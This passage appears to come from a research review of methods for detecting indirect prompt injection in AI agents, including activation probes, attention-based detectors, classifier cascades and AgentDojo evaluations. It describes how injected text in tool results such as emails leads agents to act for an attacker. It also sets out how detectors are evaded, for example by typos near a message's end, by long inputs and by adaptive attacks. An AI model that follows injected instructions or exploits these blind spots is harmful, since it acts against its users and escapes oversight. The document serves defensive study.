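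They also looked into what the probes respond to. At the start of each model's reasoning, they asked it to choose between paired statements about its situation, then compared its answers with the probe scores. Of 128 candidate statements, the plain statement that a prompt-injection risk was present was never the best match for the scores. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A probe that responds mainly to directives could well raise false alarms on ordinary emails, which often contain directives. These correlations don't establish what causes a high score.

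### Using the score to change the agent's reasoning

The agents often failed to act on the information in their hidden states, so Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a warning. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning against following injections, on that turn and the next three. They tested this on the eight hardest settings from two applications that the probe had not seen in training, and compared it with inserting the warning on every turn.

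| Model | ASR: no defence | ASR: always on | ASR: probe-triggered | Benign utility: no defence | Benign utility: always on | Benign utility: probe-triggered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |

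The inserted passage accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success, since it works about as well without the probe. The probe preserves benign utility by leaving most harmless turns alone. Each utility figure comes from 291 runs, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the roughly ten-point losses with the always-on version are probably real. A plain reminder attached to every tool result did almost as well for Qwen3.5-27B (0.1% ASR and 89.0% utility) but left Qwen3-8B with an ASR of 18.2%.

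### TaskTracker: before and after reading

Users can ask for almost anything, and the hidden state reflects their request as well as any attack. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) present in *Get my drift?*, tries to separate the two by taking the last token's hidden state twice, once when the model has only the user's request and again when it has the request and the outside document. The probe then scores the difference:

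Δh = h(request and document) − h(request)

For the email assistant, this is the change the supplier's message makes to a model already set to write a summary. The task should stay the same if the message is only about a delivery date, but an instruction to create an event should shift it. The researchers call this shift task drift.

The probe was trained on encyclopedia passages with unrelated, mostly harmless instructions inserted, and tested on malicious instructions and jailbreaks absent from the training data. With the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.99 for all six models. In another test, the same questions appeared as instructions in the attacks and as natural prose in the harmless texts. A probe on an early layer did little better than guessing (0.577), while probes on later layers reached 0.989 or more. This suggests that the later layers encode whether a question is posed as an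 instruction, not just its topic.

TaskTracker's AUROC dropped to 0.934 on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included long documents, tool use and several languages. On the same set, Meta's first Prompt Guard scored 0.728 and Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier whose training data resembled the test, scored 0.959. After retraining on the same data as Prompt Shields, TaskTracker reached 0.989.

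### Attention Tracker: where the model's attention goes

Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that under attack, some heads move their weight from the user's instruction to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect.

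Their detector computes a focus score for each of these heads. In their published code, it is:

focus = attention on the instruction / (attention on the instruction + attention on the data)

If the last token gives the request a total weight of 0.6 and the email 0.2, the focus is 0.75. An injected line that reverses those weights lowers the focus to 0.25. The detector averages the scores and flags the input when the average is too low.

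The researchers ran 30 generated sentences through the model with and without a simple injection to find the relevant heads. They kept a head only if its average attention to the instruction on harmless text, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average under attack plus four standard deviations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) passed. On two datasets of short texts, the detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models.

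The method did much worse on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) reproduced the short-text result in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, but measured an average AUROC of only 0.57 on AgentDojo. The focus scores of attacks and harmless items largely overlapped, which they attributed to long, structured tool results. Choosing the heads on AgentDojo data raised the average only to 0.62. In one model, about 42% of heads attended *more* to the user's request during an attack, and the original selection rule discards such heads.

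Kawasaki and Lee's own version gives every head a learned positive or negative weight. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. Their AgentDojo sample had just 51 examples, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The drop from short texts to agents is still large enough to take seriously, particularly for a method that Hung and colleagues presented as needing no training on real attacks.

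*RAP-ID* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines three internal signals: how much attention a text draws away from the system prompt, how much the text resembles a system instruction, and whether it activates concepts linked to risk.

### PIShield: any instruction in the data

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) put only the outside text through the model, without comparing it with the user's request, and train a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to detect whether the text contains an instruction. They trained the probe on 20,000 examples, half of them with injected instructions, and included harmless texts of up to 10,000 words. They also tested TaskTracker and Attention Tracker on the same benchmarks as PIShield.

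| Detector | Harmless short texts flagged | Harmless long texts flagged | Attacks missed, average | Seconds per text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 1.4% | 0.03 |
| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71–86% | 31.7% | 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 55.3% | 0.04 |

The ranges cover four sets of short texts and two sets of long ones. PIShield's developers ran this comparison, and their training data included long texts, so the comparison probably favours PIShield. But the false alarms on long texts fit what Kawasaki and Lee found for Attention Tracker on agents.

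PIShield's main weakness is that it detects instructions, including legitimate ones. A supplier might write "please confirm the delivery address", and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions like this can cause false alarms. A user may also ask an agent to follow the steps in a document. The probe reads only the document, so it can't tell either case from an attack.

It is also unclear where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in a Llama model without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and concluded that this training is critical. But Dong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 from two Qwen models that also lacked it. The two teams used different models, data and measures, so both results could be right.

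### Probes that follow a conversation

Some attacks are spread over several turns, each of which looks harmless when a classifier scores it alone. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) tracks how the model's hidden state moves from turn to turn. The hidden state moves each time the attack changes direction, so its total movement is much greater than in an ordinary conversation. When the classifier was also given five numbers summarising this movement, its detection rate on synthetic conversations rose from 76.2% to 93.8%.

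The results depended heavily on the training data and how it was labelled. On real chatbot conversations, the probe detected 47–71% of attacks, even when its training set included similar conversations. On a mix of three sources, it detected 89.4% at a 2.4% false-positive rate. When Kulkarni labelled whole conversations as attack or harmless, without marking the stage each turn had reached, the probe wrongly flagged 50–59% of harmless conversations.

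### What a probe costs and who can run one

A linear probe on the main model's activations adds almost no computation. The product already has to run a model with billions of parameters over the input, and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

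Some designs lose part of this advantage. TaskTracker needs activations from two separate inputs. PIShield needs its own pass because it processes the document without the user's request. Attention Tracker uses attention weights, which efficient software never stores in full. In Kawasaki and Lee's test with 2,048 tokens, storing these weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes when saving hidden states for an ordinary probe. They think better code could reduce the memory use, since the detector needs only the last token's attention weights.

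Whoever runs a probe needs access to the model's internals, which in practice means having the weights or being the company that serves the model. A business that uses a closed model over the internet receives only text, so it has to rely on the provider to run the probe.

A workaround is to run the text through a second, open model and probe that one instead. PIShield uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by default. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other agents to Qwen3-8B, and a probe on that model's activations did about as well as probes on the agents' own activations. This approach requires an extra pass through the second model. It also loses one attraction of probing, that the probe reads the same internal state that will determine the agent's next action.

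Probes are also tied to a particular model, because each weight in w applies to a position in that model's hidden state, and the same position means something different in another model. Kulkarni found that probes did not transfer between model families. A developer who replaces the main model therefore has to collect new activations and train a new probe. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that a high AUROC does not prove that a probe has learned to detect malicious content.

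### A cheap filter in front of a slower check

Because a probe needs so little compute, it makes a good first filter in a layered design, or cascade. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described cascades that start with a probe. Both companies built theirs to detect users asking for dangerous help (misuse), not prompt injection.

Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, targets jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute by 23.7%. Anthropic then tried one classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together, which more than halved successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers but needed 50% more compute. To reduce this, the final design uses a linear probe to screen every exchange, and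 a combination of probe and classifier checks only the ones it flags. The whole system adds about 1% to compute, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

If the system blocks an item only when both stages flag it, then:

detection rate = share of attacks the probe flags × share of those that the second check confirms

false-positive rate = share of harmless items the probe flags × share of those that the second check confirms

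Suppose the probe flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless items, and the second check confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and 1% of the flagged harmless items. Together they detect 93.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and the second check runs on only about one item in 20. The second check cannot catch the 2% of attacks that the probe misses, so operators set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at the first stage.

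Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade with two thresholds on requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. A cheaper setting still beat Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of Gemini's cost. The drawback is that Gemini never checks harmless requests that score above the upper threshold.

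### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues' main practical lesson is that probes that average their scores over all tokens, as many do, can miss a short attack in a long text. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any text whose average is above zero. The average is 0.2 in a text of 100 tokens, which the probe flags, but about −0.99 in a text of 10,000 tokens, which it misses.

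The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
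| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking the highest token score helps detect short attacks, but a long harmless text has many more chances to produce one high score. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. Training on long prompts worked equally well but took 22 times the resources.

The error rates don't carry over to prompt injection, because a request for help with a cyberattack has a recognisable subject and an injected calendar event may not. The length problem probably still applies, since agents read long web pages and files. Probes that read only the final token, such as Dong and colleagues', avoid the averaging, but they depend on the main model carrying the evidence forward to that token. Dong and colleagues capped the agents' input at 32,000 tokens, so their results don't show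 how well such probes work on longer inputs.

Google has put probes based on this work into its Gemini products. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

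## Tests on labelled data: how well classifiers tell attacks from harmless text

The simplest way to test a classifier is to run it on items already labelled as attacks or harmless and compare its scores with the labels. Because no agent has to run, researchers can score thousands of items quickly. They report an AUROC, or a detection rate at a chosen false-positive rate.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, labelled tool results without using a language model. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls once in the clean application and once with attacks planted in its data, and labelled a tool result as injected if the two runs returned different text. For example, the supplier's email would mention only the delivery date in the clean run, but would also contain the line about Pancake day in the other.

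Tests on labelled data measure only the classifier's scores, so they can't show how many attacks a product would stop in use. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on detection against an adaptive attacker. This limit doesn't apply to false-positive rates, because they don't depend on the attacker.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

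Developers usually train a classifier on one part of each dataset and test it on the other, so both parts share the same style and format. If one dataset contains only harmless business emails and another only jailbreaks, a classifier can score well just by recognising which dataset an item came from, which researchers call shortcut learning.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much training and testing on the same datasets inflates results. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items in total, including indirect injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text, and trained linear probes on the activations of four open models. For the usual test, Fomin mixed all the datasets before splitting them into training and test data. For the stricter test, Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained the probes on the others and tested them on the one left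 out.

| Model that the probe reads | AUROC, mixed datasets | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama model, the probe ranked 8.8% of attack-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Performance fell much more on some datasets than on others. On a dataset of real, harmless business emails from Enron, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had trained on none (the two figures come from different samples). Results also varied between models. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks inside tool results, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

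A separate classifier that read the Llama model's activations identified each item's source dataset 89% of the time, against about 6% for random guessing. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, though it rose by 21 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. Six other remedies changed accuracy by one point or less. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since deleting the 14 most suspicious features from one version of the classifier barely changed its AUROC.

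Text classifiers have the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy for a detector tested on a random tenth of its data, and 75.5% when the researchers excluded three types of attack from training. In the random test, 70.1% of prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Fomin also tested three existing text-based detectors on indirect injections in emails, tables and code. The last column shows what the Llama probe detected at the same false-positive rate, on datasets it was not trained on.

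| Detector | Indirect injections detected | Harmless items flagged | Detected by the probe at the same false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge | 7.1% | 4.4% | 64.9% |

Llama Guard is Meta's filter for harmful content, so its low detection rate here is unsurprising. Prompt Guard 2 beat the probe at the strictest false-positive rate, the closest to what a product that blocks flagged items would need. The prompted judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate test of four prompts, its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, but the prompt that reached 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

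### Shortcuts in agent conversations

Testing a classifier on held-out datasets can't reveal a shortcut that exists in all of them. Kale and Vishwanath found such a shortcut in the standard test for probes on agents, which Dong and colleagues also used. This test takes its harmless examples from other turns in the same attacked conversations. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool result longer, so a probe can do well by tracking position in the conversation and text length.

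Kale and Vishwanath tested six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, in about 23,000 AgentDojo runs each. They then trained a classifier on seven numbers, without any text or activations. Four of the numbers described the position in the conversation, such as how many messages came before, and three gave the lengths of the prompt and tool results. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96–0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, close to the 0.97–1.00 of standard probes.

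The researchers then built harmless cases that match each attack at the same turn of the same task. For the supplier's email, they would be:

- a clean twin, which is the same email without the injected line
- a look-alike, which has the attack's formatting but contains only a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

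The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to 0.65–0.75 when it had to tell attacks from their clean twins. The standard probes still ranked attacks above their twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, but at the default threshold they also flagged most of the twins.

To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes, whole conversations that contained no attack, and attacks without their usual formatting to the training data. They also changed the training method for the linear classifier, so they tested the new method on the standard data as well to separate its effect from that of the added data. The table gives medians over the six models.

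| | Standard probe | New method, standard data | New method, matched data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar applications: clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Familiar applications: look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Familiar applications: harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Familiar applications: successful attacks flagged | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| New applications: clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
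| New applications: look-alikes flagged | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| New applications: harmless instructions flagged | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| New applications: successful attacks flagged | 80% | 69% | 82% |

The rows for harmless cases use the default threshold of 0.5. The rows for successful attacks (those the agent carried out) use a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications.

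Most of the fall in false alarms came from the matched data. The share of successful attacks flagged rose from 79% to 95%, but most of that rise came from the new method, which reached 91% on the standard data. The test included only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model in familiar applications, and the improvement over the standard probe was statistically clear for three of the six models.

To check whether the matching mattered, the researchers added harmless turns from other points in the conversation instead of clean twins. This reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 45%, while adding the same number of twins reduced it to 22%. A developer who collects more unmatched harmless data would therefore get only part of the benefit.

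At the default threshold, the improved probe sent 74,000 tool results per million for a second check, compared with 315,000 for the standard probe and 211,000 for the new method trained on the standard data. When the threshold was based on normal traffic, the standard probe sent only 20,000 and the improved one 21,000, so the main benefit of the improved probe to an operator who sets the threshold this way would be catching more attacks.

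The gains were less reliable in new applications. The improved probe flagged between 69% and 94% of successful attacks, depending on the model. When the researchers set the threshold using the new application's own normal traffic, it flagged a median of 74%, compared with 87% for the standard probe. They attribute this to the strict threshold, which lies above the scores of most clean twins and so hides the standard probe's main fault.

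A classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the latest tool result had an AUROC of 0.99 against clean twins in new applications, compared with 0.92 for the improved probe. It flagged 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the new application's traffic, but only 38% with the threshold carried over from the training applications. AgentDojo's attacks reuse a few templates, which probably makes counting words look more effective than it would be against varied attacks. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account per application, so any classifier trained on an application might partly learn to recognise that account.

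### Scrambled banners and ordinary typos

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent that operates websites from screenshots. They added banners with injected instructions to the screenshots and trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. The probe distinguished screens with these banners from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998.

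A further test changed what the banners contained but kept their position, size and colours the same. Banners of scrambled letters scored as high as the malicious ones, and the probe's AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.489, about what guessing would give. The AUROC was 0.718 for telling malicious banners from ones with harmless instructions, and 0.990 for telling them from plain coloured rectangles. The probe therefore responded mostly to the presence of text in a banner, though it may have picked up something about the meaning. The test included only 20 attacked screens, so the 0.489 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.65.

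For injections in a page's underlying text or in tool results, a classifier using four numbers about step position and prompt length reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the difference in length from a clean copy of the same step. A live system has no such copy, so the classifier isn't usable as a detector, and its perfect score shows a weakness in the test.

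Small changes to a message can also lower a probe's detection rate, even when the meaning stays the same. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe on 29 datasets to detect malicious messages, including prompt injections, jailbreaks and scams. They then added ordinary typing errors to the test messages, an average of about three characters per message. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

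The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the user's message. A single typo rotated the hidden state vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. A typo in the last few words can therefore lower an attack's score enough to take it below the threshold, while one early in a long message barely affects the probe.

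To fix this, David and colleagues added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message, retrained the probe to read the hidden state at the end of that passage, and discarded the passage before the main model replied. Detection on messages with errors rose to 98.7%. Retraining the original probe on messages with typos raised detection only to 93.8%. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost half a point or less to these errors, but one that took a plain average lost 17 points when every second word contained a typo.

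Unfamiliar data reduced detection far more than typos did. On seven held-out datasets that contained both attacks and harmless items, the original probe detected an average of 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, even without typos. The extra passage raised that average to 47.2%.

### The best detector depends on the benchmark

A detector that comes first on one benchmark may do badly on another. Liu tested 15 released text detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain tool results, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The detection rates below are at a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark. The last two columns use each detector's default threshold and count a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless tool results.

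| Detector | BIPIA attacks detected | AgentDojo attacks detected | τ-bench attacks detected | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
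| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 classifiers on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless tool result that contained only a notice that a password had been updated. Prompt Guard 2 detected between 10.4% and 69.4% of the attacks here, compared with 97.5% of direct jailbreaks in Meta's own test at the same false-positive rate.

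The training data explains much of PIGuard's result. Its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which included none of the test attacks but had the same kinds of emails and tables around the attacks. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts outside tool results. Having seen these instructions before didn't help PIGuard, which detected 52.1% of the tool results that contained them and 55.8% of those that contained new instructions. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions. The detector scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between five of its main training sources and any of the three benchmarks.

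*BrowseSafe++* (2026) also supports training detectors on the kind of input they will read. The benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of attacked and harmless web pages, and most of the injections come from real websites. The best general model prompted to act as a detector wrongly flagged 14–15% of harmless pages. A much smaller text detector trained for the task, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4%, depending on the page format.

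Detectors' rankings by false-positive rate on tool results were much more consistent between benchmarks than their rankings by detection rate. Liu ranked the detectors on AgentDojo and τ-bench and compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 for false positives and only 0.28 for detection at a 1% false-positive rate. False-positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of those on tool results. Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. Formatting contributes to this gap. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection, though at a 1% false-positive rate it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

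Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA attacks inject a harmless task unrelated to the user's request, similar to adding Pancake Day to a calendar. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%. The last group included two general language models, which Liu gave both the user's request and the text. Liu asked them about actions the user had not requested, but did not test whether wording the prompt differently would have helped.

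### Detecting an injection or detecting its success

*BrowseSafe++* tested fifteen of its models both as detectors and as agents. Some could identify injections when asked but followed the same injections while carrying out a task. A classifier can likewise be good at detecting injected text in general but poor at detecting the attacks that work.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this for five methods that read a model's internal state. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two open models. They counted an attack as successful if a separate language model judged that the answer materially followed the injected instruction. 800 attacks succeeded against the Qwen model and 569 against the Gemma model.

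The table gives the AUROC of PIShield, Attention Tracker, Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, J-Lens and Role Confusion for distinguishing attacks from harmless inputs. PIShield detects instructions in outside text. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's request to the outside text. J-Lens translates activations into words the model may be about to use and looks for ones related to attacks. Role Confusion measures how closely the model's internal representation of outside text resembles that of its system instructions.

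| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost the same AUROC across all the Qwen attacks, 0.793 and 0.794. An operator who compared only these overall scores would miss that Attention Tracker was far better on the attacks that worked.

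Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection gives a strong signal but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one can influence the answer without looking much like an attack. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring that influence, because it tracks how much the model draws on the outside text as it begins to answer. The evidence is only correlational, and successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in length or wording.

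The ranking of the five methods may not hold in other tests. Gupta and Tembey had to adapt several of them to a common format in which labels clearly separated the user's task from the outside text. They also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that had succeeded. In Kawasaki and Lee's test on AgentDojo's long tool results, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing.

Other evidence supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a study of six models in which a detector trained to recognise injections did so perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but was much worse at predicting which would succeed (0.707). A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953. Kale and Vishwanath tested an improved probe, which reads the same position as Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, on new applications. It separated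 attacks from their clean counterparts with AUROCs of 0.96–1.00 when the agent obeyed the attack and 0.81–0.98 when the agent ignored it. The overall detection rate of a probe like this may therefore understate the share of dangerous attacks it catches, while PIShield's may overstate that share.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the main model, so a developer who trains a classifier to predict success would have to run the attacks again to get new labels after updating that model. A classifier trained to detect any attack, successful or not, can also alert an operator to failed attacks, which are useful evidence that someone is targeting the system.

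### Choosing a detector

An operator can start by testing detectors on harmless tool results from its own agent, which requires no attacks and will rule out many detectors. The sample has to be fairly large. Horizon-Labs' detector flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would have about a one-in-20 chance of doing the same. On the larger τ-bench set, the Horizon-Labs detector's false-positive rate was 0.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 independent harmless results without a single flag.

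The operator can use the same harmless traffic to set the threshold. A developer's default is unlikely to suit every application, since the best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The operator should set the threshold on one part of the traffic and measure false alarms on another. Both steps should be repeated when the tools or their output formats change.

To measure the detection rate, the operator should place attacks inside the kinds of tool results the agent reads, and the detector's developer should be able to show that neither the attacks nor the surrounding text came from the training data. The operator can easily test the same tool results without the attacks, because they already have those versions. If the detector flags an email both with and without the injected line, flagging the attack is little evidence that it can recognise injections.

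It also helps to run the attacks against the agent without a classifier and record which succeed, since those are the ones a classifier needs to stop. This takes many more attacks than a simple detection test because only some succeed. The agents in Kale and Vishwanath's main tests obeyed 9% to 30% of attacks, so 1,000 attempts would yield roughly 90 to 300 successes. If a detector flags 95 of 100 successful attacks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

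## Experiments that run agents with and without a classifier

The most direct way to measure how many attacks a classifier stops is to run the same agent on the same tasks and attacks, with and without the classifier, and compare the attack success rates. Unlike a detection rate, this comparison reflects whether the missed attacks work and what the agent does after a warning or a block.

The ASR alone can mislead, because a classifier that blocked every tool result would bring it to zero but make the agent useless. Researchers therefore also run the tasks without attacks, with the classifier off and on, and compare benign utility. Many also report utility under attack, which is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. In the example of the supplier's email, the assistant would have to write the summary and leave the calendar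 alone.

### The AgentDojo test bed

Researchers usually run these experiments on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote its 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired each task with every goal in the same application.

| Application | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Workplace chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
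| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In the original 2024 tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and a separate detector lowered that to 8%. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code, so the average attack success rate depends on the mix of goals. That mix has since changed, and the version used in *The Agent Knew* (2026) has 35 goals, so comparing success rates between versions is risky.

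Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add new attacks to AgentDojo, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. But many later experiments used only the attacks that came with it, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often than the attacks in those experiments did.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how success is scored. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same agent runs in two ways. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted gave an ASR of 21.7%. Checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%. For the email assistant, the first rule would count any new calendar event, even one the user had asked for. The same paper describes a fault that removed 91% of the injected texts before the agent could read them, although those runs were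 still counted as attacks.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* reports flawed success measures and software bugs after tests on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Scoring the runs with and without a classifier the same way doesn't fully solve the problem, because a classifier can't prevent successes that were counted by mistake.

### A detector that also blocks ordinary work

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested Protect AI's DeBERTa detector, among other defences, on AgentDojo with three open models. They set the detector to reject whatever it flagged. The table shows benign utility and, for the strongest of their three attack sets, the other two measures.

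| Model | Detector | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | Off | 61.86% | 56.27% | 26.45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | On | 39.18% | 31.40% | 4.11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Off | 49.48% | 35.09% | 22.23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | On | 34.02% | 24.97% | 5.27% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 83.51% | 65.96% | 29.82% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 37.11% | 36.25% | 6.32% |

With gpt-oss-120b, the detector prevented 84% of the attacks that succeeded without it. In runs without attacks, it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed from 60 of 97 to 38.

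False alarms explain the loss. If the detector flags a harmless email from the supplier, the assistant has nothing to summarise. If every task needed four tool results and failed if any one was missing, a false-positive rate of about 11% per result would produce the fall seen with gpt-oss-120b.

The detector's real false-positive rate on AgentDojo seems to be higher. Liu measured a rate of 30.1% at the default threshold, with false alarms in 69.1% of tasks. If all those tasks had failed, gpt-oss-120b would have completed about 19% of all tasks. It completed 39%, so either the agent often completed tasks without the missing result or Yu and colleagues used a less sensitive setting.

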